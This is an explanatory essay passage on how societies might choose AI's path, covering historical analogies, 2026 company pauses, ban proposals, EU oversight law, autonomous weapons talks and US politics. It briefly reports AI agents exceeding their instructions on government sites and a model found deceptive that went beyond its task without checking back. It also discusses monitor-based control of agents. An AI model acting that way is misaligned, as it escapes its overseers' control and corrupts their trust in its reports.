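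Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, were very profitable. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every country has now joined, and they have phased out almost all of the chemicals it covers.

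Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which worked like the penalty in the race game, and a fund helped poorer countries comply. Scientists could also detect breaches. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

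AI shares one of these advantages, since only a few companies make the most advanced models and chips. But it has no equivalent of the new coolants, which kept food just as cold, because nobody knows how to provide everything people want from advanced AI without the dangers. Scientists also can't detect a reckless training run by measuring the air.

Nuclear weapons provide evidence for both sides. The United States built the first ones partly out of fear that Germany would build them first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but this was rare, and the work went on. The United States and the Soviet Union later built tens of thousands of warheads.

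President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, though this took some luck as well as restraint. Countries feared retaliation, and some relied on an ally's protection instead of building their own weapons. It also helped that making the material for a bomb takes large plants, which inspectors can monitor.

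Training the most advanced AI similarly takes large data centres full of scarce chips, which inspectors could count. But a finished model is a set of files that people can copy. It is also useful in almost any office, so rejecting AI would deprive a country's hospitals and businesses of a tool they want, which rejecting nuclear weapons does not do.

### What companies held back in 2026

AI companies held back models and findings in 2026, mostly without being legally required to. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. This was its second such pause in three months.

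A few days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had found high levels of deception in the model and that it would go beyond its task without checking back. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers normally want.

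In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and in December they withheld the details, according to a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret, which gives others time to switch to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. The companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the middle of 2027.

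They did not agree to stop looking for weaknesses. They argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they note that American laboratories are not the only ones. The determinists have a point, because the weaknesses had always existed and two companies found some independently within months. A third could probably do the same. Secrecy can delay an attack but can't remove the weaknesses, so its value depends on how quickly people switch.

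These cases show that a company can hold back something valuable when it sees a danger, even under heavy competition, but they are poor evidence that it will keep doing so. OpenAI introduced a successor to the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Anthropic's restriction lasted about two months before a comparable model went on general release. Delays this short can't show whether a company would fall behind if it held back for years.

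Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of OpenAI's decision but objects that a private company made it. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and companies further behind had an even stronger reason to release theirs quickly. The public also had to trust OpenAI's account of the problem and its planned fix. Jackson wants governments to assess models before release, which could provide the penalty and detection that the race game requires.

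A government can do this for companies within its borders, but nobody has that authority over both the United States and China. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown, yet President Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". He said it was leading China "by a lot" and meant to stay ahead. A large lead would also make it safest to slow down, but only if the leader can tell how fast its rival is catching up.

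The two countries did agree that month to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with one of its models. But neither government has publicly explained who would run the channel or what would follow a warning. Such warnings could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but they would not reveal that a country was cutting corners, and there is no penalty for doing so. The Montreal Protocol also started modestly, by requiring countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and governments agreed to a full phase-out three years later.

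## Which paths of development are on offer

People who think societies can choose how AI develops disagree about what to choose. Some want to stop building the most powerful systems, and others want to steer developers towards safer or more useful kinds of AI. A third group wants to reserve certain decisions for people, and a fourth wants to keep developing AI with few rules. These paths can overlap, since a country could ban the largest models and still pay for better medical software.

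### Stopping or pausing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading company stopped. In October 2025 the institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. A signatory explained in Asia Times that this meant a ban rather than another pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right.

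The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets two conditions for lifting its proposed ban on superintelligence. Scientists must broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and the public must strongly support it. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly would meet the first condition, but people might still reject it because it would take their jobs or give its owners too much power. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met. Its basic argument is still good, because people can lift a ban later but may be unable to undo superintelligence.

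Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty in November 2025 to carry out such a ban. Under it, the United States and China would lead a group of countries in capping the computing power anyone could use to train a model, keeping large collections of AI chips where inspectors could visit them, and restricting research into more efficient training.

Restricting research is the most intrusive of these measures, but a cap on computing power would not stay effective for long without it. Suppose the cap is a hundredth of what the largest models use today, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a sixth each year, which is close to some recent estimates. After a little over two and a half years, a developer who obeyed the cap could train a model as capable as today's largest, because 6^2.6 is roughly 100. Inspectors would find it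 much harder to tell whether a scientist had thought of a better method than to count chips.

Four nonprofits have asked a court to stop five AI companies from developing or releasing new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. The nonprofits cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity. In their complaint, they object that no other industry may treat its unsafe products "as inevitable".

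The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the suit challenges practices that include using AI systems to improve AI systems, and that no court has ruled yet. The nonprofits will have to show that building these models is unlawful and not merely dangerous, which is difficult when no law specifically forbids it. If the case goes ahead, though, the companies may have to hand over internal safety records, which could help lawmakers even if the nonprofits lose.

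A victory in California would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue. Every proposal to stop has the same problem, because a country that stops can't easily tell whether its rivals have stopped too. The race game shows why it may expect them to continue.

### Steering towards some kinds of AI

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to develop protective technologies first. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that some inventions mainly help defenders. Examples include vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that a computer has proved free of certain bugs. A world with plenty of such inventions could cope better with dangerous AI, whoever builds it. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could repair their software.

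But a tool that finds weaknesses is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and a defence works only where people install it. If 10,000 companies receive a fix and 95% install it within a month, attackers still have 500 targets. As a fallback in case defence isn't enough, Buterin also proposed in 2025 that large AI chips should work only with fresh approval each week from several international bodies, which could then cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

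Yoshua Bengio, who led the international safety report, wants to build systems that predict without pursuing goals. In 2025 he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI", which would form theories to explain what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It could help researchers and also screen an AI agent's actions. When the agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the software would block the action if that probability was too high.

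The limit has to account for how often the agent acts. If the limit were one in 1,000, an agent that took 10,000 actions, each with a risk just below that, would cause about ten serious harms. The predictor also has to be very accurate. Bongard, the fast judgement model, was wrong about more than a third of simulated actions, far too many for this job.

Anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action. Customers also pay for agents because they want the work done. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop his approach, but its initial funding of about $30 million is far less than companies spend on agents. His idea is more promising as a safeguard on agents than as a replacement for them.

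The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu are more concerned about workers. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argues that AI which imitates people lets employers replace them, so workers lose income and bargaining power, while AI that helps people do things they couldn't do before makes them more valuable. Acemoglu, with David Autor and Simon Johnson, argues that governments should fund research into AI that helps people in this way and stop taxing workers more heavily than machines.

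Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at about 25% or more, but equipment and software at about 5%. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and software that could do the job costs $55,000. The table treats each tax as a simple surcharge.

| Tax rates | Cost of the worker | Cost of the software |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on labour, 5% on software | $62,500 | $57,750 |
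| 15% on both | $57,500 | $63,250 |

With unequal taxes, the company replaces the worker even though she is cheaper before tax. Equal rates would correct this. But if the software's price fell to $5,000, no plausible change in tax rates would save her job, so this reform matters only when the worker and the software cost about the same.

Software that helps workers can also come to replace them. Brynjolfsson's study of customer support found that software suggesting replies made inexperienced agents much more productive. Developers could use the replies that agents accept or correct to train a model to answer customers alone. Government subsidies for software that helps workers might therefore end up helping to fund their replacement.

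### Keeping some decisions for people

Reserving decisions for people restricts how organisations use AI, without limiting how capable it becomes. Supporters of this approach include human rights groups and Pope Leo XIV, whose *Magnifica Humanitas* defends human dignity in the time of AI. The European Union has gone furthest in writing it into law.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right doesn't apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly agrees to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in, and can explain their side and contest the decision.

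The word "solely" could have made the rule easy to avoid, because a bank might pay an employee to approve whatever the program decides. European data protection authorities closed much of this gap in guidance from 2018, which says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only produced a score and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

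The European Commission later proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a wider revision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft from the member states appeared to have dropped this proposal, though the draft could still change.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. The article was due to apply to many of these systems from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days earlier and postponed it.

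The EU's most detailed rules on human oversight will now apply to stand-alone AI systems from December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These include systems for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the date as August 2, 2028. Companies therefore have another 12 to 20 months to comply.

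### Why a signature is not control

A person controls a machine's decision only if she can tell when it is wrong, has time to check it, and can reject it without being punished, none of which can be inferred from her signature on it.

Her signature can even make things worse by shielding the officials who bought the system from criticism, which gives them less reason to repair it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she could barely influence, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

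In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examines 41 such policies. He concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. He wants agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm. His conclusion is a serious objection to Article 14, which requires developers to make oversight possible but can't ensure that a tired official notices mistakes. Agencies could test the oversight by planting wrong decisions, as in the housing benefit example.

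In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds approving each person an AI system had marked as a target in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was male. The army denied relying on the system in this way and said analysts examined each target independently. If Abraham's sources were right, officers approved these targets with very little judgement, even though lives depended on their decisions.

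### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Rolling text* (2025), by the treaty's expert group, describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Under the text, states should limit such a system's targets, area, duration and number of attacks. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission and make sure people can switch it off in time, but a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

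This is a sensible way to define control. A commander who allows a system to attack only tanks, in an empty valley, for one hour decides much more about whom it might kill than an officer who approves 200 targets an hour, with 18 seconds for each.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a machine might attack a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. It also recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it could be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

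The expert group adopted its final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the text still requires human control and judgement, but that Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations or whether a system is predictable, reliable and explainable. This is a significant loss because a commander can't control a weapon whose behaviour she can't predict.

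States also disagree about what counts as the human control they agreed to. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia supports human control but wants each state to choose its form. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says control need not be constant or direct. Turkey has a point, since a limit set in advance can be real control. But if every state can define control for itself, a state could say the officer with 18 seconds was exercising it.

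On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Three weeks later, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The CCW acts only by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

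Existing laws of war still apply to these weapons, and Russia considers them sufficient. States that disagree could negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines. When talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban in 1996, a group of governments wrote their own treaty the next year. More than 160 countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Such a ban can weaken when its members' neighbours stay outside it. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

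### Pressing on with few rules

Supporters of rapid development argue that delay also causes deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will do so. Microsoft's diagnostic system, for example, did far better than physicians on difficult written cases. If such a system works as well with real patients, some people will die because their hospital got it a year late.

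People can agree about the value of medicine and still disagree about whether to delay AI, because they can differ on how a delay would affect the risk of human extinction. Suppose that a million people would die because AI was delayed by a year. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. But nobody can measure whether a delay would achieve even this seemingly small reduction, and it could increase the risk if a less careful country took the lead.

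Medical gains also don't always need the most powerful general systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can't act as an agent, but it has helped biologists all over the world. Faster discovery won't necessarily bring treatments to patients much sooner, because trials of new drugs take years. But Microsoft built its diagnostic system on general language models, so a ban on improving those models would sacrifice some benefits.

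The other main argument is rivalry with China. President Trump wants the United States to stay ahead, and Swenson reports that he has encouraged companies to police themselves, although he is open to more safeguards. A government has good reason to worry about an authoritarian rival with better cyberweapons. But a lead over China wouldn't protect Americans from losing control of an American system, and a rival that steals a finished model gets most of the benefit of building it.

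### Who is choosing now

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump. Duball describes it as a form of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

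In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January. These dates make the accord easier to check, but a company that misses them breaks no law. The companies also choose their own auditors, as Enron did. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts for years while earning large fees from the company. Accountants have legal duties to investors, but the accord gives AI auditors no equivalent duty to the public. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

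Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three stronger proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
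| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm to others, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to the race game's combination of detection and penalties, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law. They would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

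China's economic planning agency announced on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that a runaway increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. The announcement and the essay weaken the argument that American restraint is pointless because China doesn't care about the danger, though neither proves that China would accept limits on its most advanced models.

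Schools have moved faster than national governments. New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students in September, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Teachers can enforce such a ban in a classroom, but they can hardly enforce it at home.

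Polls suggest that the public wants more caution. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) takes its title from the main result of an American survey. A comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites another poll, in which 64% opposed building superhuman AI until it is proven safe and 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. The wording probably increased the opposition, because few people will say they want something unproven. Respondents also give nothing up by answering, whereas a real ban might delay a treatment or raise the price of a service they use.

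The next table separates rules that someone can enforce from promises and plans, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Legal force | What a breach would bring |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 on automated decisions | Binding | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Article 14 on human oversight | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most companies |
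| School bans | Binding on students in those districts | School discipline |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Bad publicity, and perhaps stricter rules |
| UN expert group's text on autonomous weapons | Not binding | Nothing beyond the existing laws of war |
| Proposals in Congress and China's planned law | Not yet law | Nothing |

### Who is heard, and how quickly

Each of these choices also depends on who makes it. The people who can act fastest usually listen to the fewest others.

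| Way of deciding | Who is heard | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Every voter, but on many issues at once | Every few years, plus the time to pass a law |
| Expert regulators | Specialists, and companies that can afford to lobby | Days to months, once a law gives them power |
| Citizens' assemblies | Randomly chosen people who study the evidence | Months, and then politicians must act |
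| Courts | People with a legal claim and the means to pursue it | Often years, though an emergency order can take days |
| Company boards | Directors, executives and major investors | Hours or days |

Voters can sometimes decide directly. In November 2026, they opposed data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. But a vote on a local data centre can't determine how a company tests its models, and the company can build elsewhere.

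Citizens' assemblies give ordinary people time to learn about a difficult subject. Ireland used one for abortion, which its politicians had avoided for years. Ninety-nine randomly chosen citizens and a judge met over five weekends from late 2016, heard from experts and people with personal experience, and recommended a much more liberal law. About two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum in May 2018. In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium discussed AI in a similar way, but they could only advise. An assembly would be well suited to deciding which decisions to reserve for people, since this is mostly a question of values, but it would be far too slow to stop a dangerous model that a company planned to release next week.

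A company board can stop a release immediately but may lack the power to make its decision last. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors objected, and he was back within five days. A regulator with legal powers would be harder to overrule, and it could hear from people who don't own shares. But it would depend heavily on companies for information, and its staff might hope to work for them later.

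Quick decisions can be combined with decisions that involve many people. A parliament or an assembly could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and which AI abilities should trigger a pause. A regulator could then stop a model within hours, and a court could later check whether the regulator had followed the rules. This arrangement would work well for a model that helps people build weapons, because a temporary stop would do little harm compared with what the weapons might do. It would help less with gradual disempowerment, which may never produce a single event that triggers a pause.

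All these arrangements mostly give a say to people within one country. A nurse in Kenya or a programmer in Brazil has no vote on what American and Chinese companies build, though the results may affect them both. Their governments can speak for them at the UN, but a few powerful states can block what most others want, as they did in the talks on autonomous weapons.
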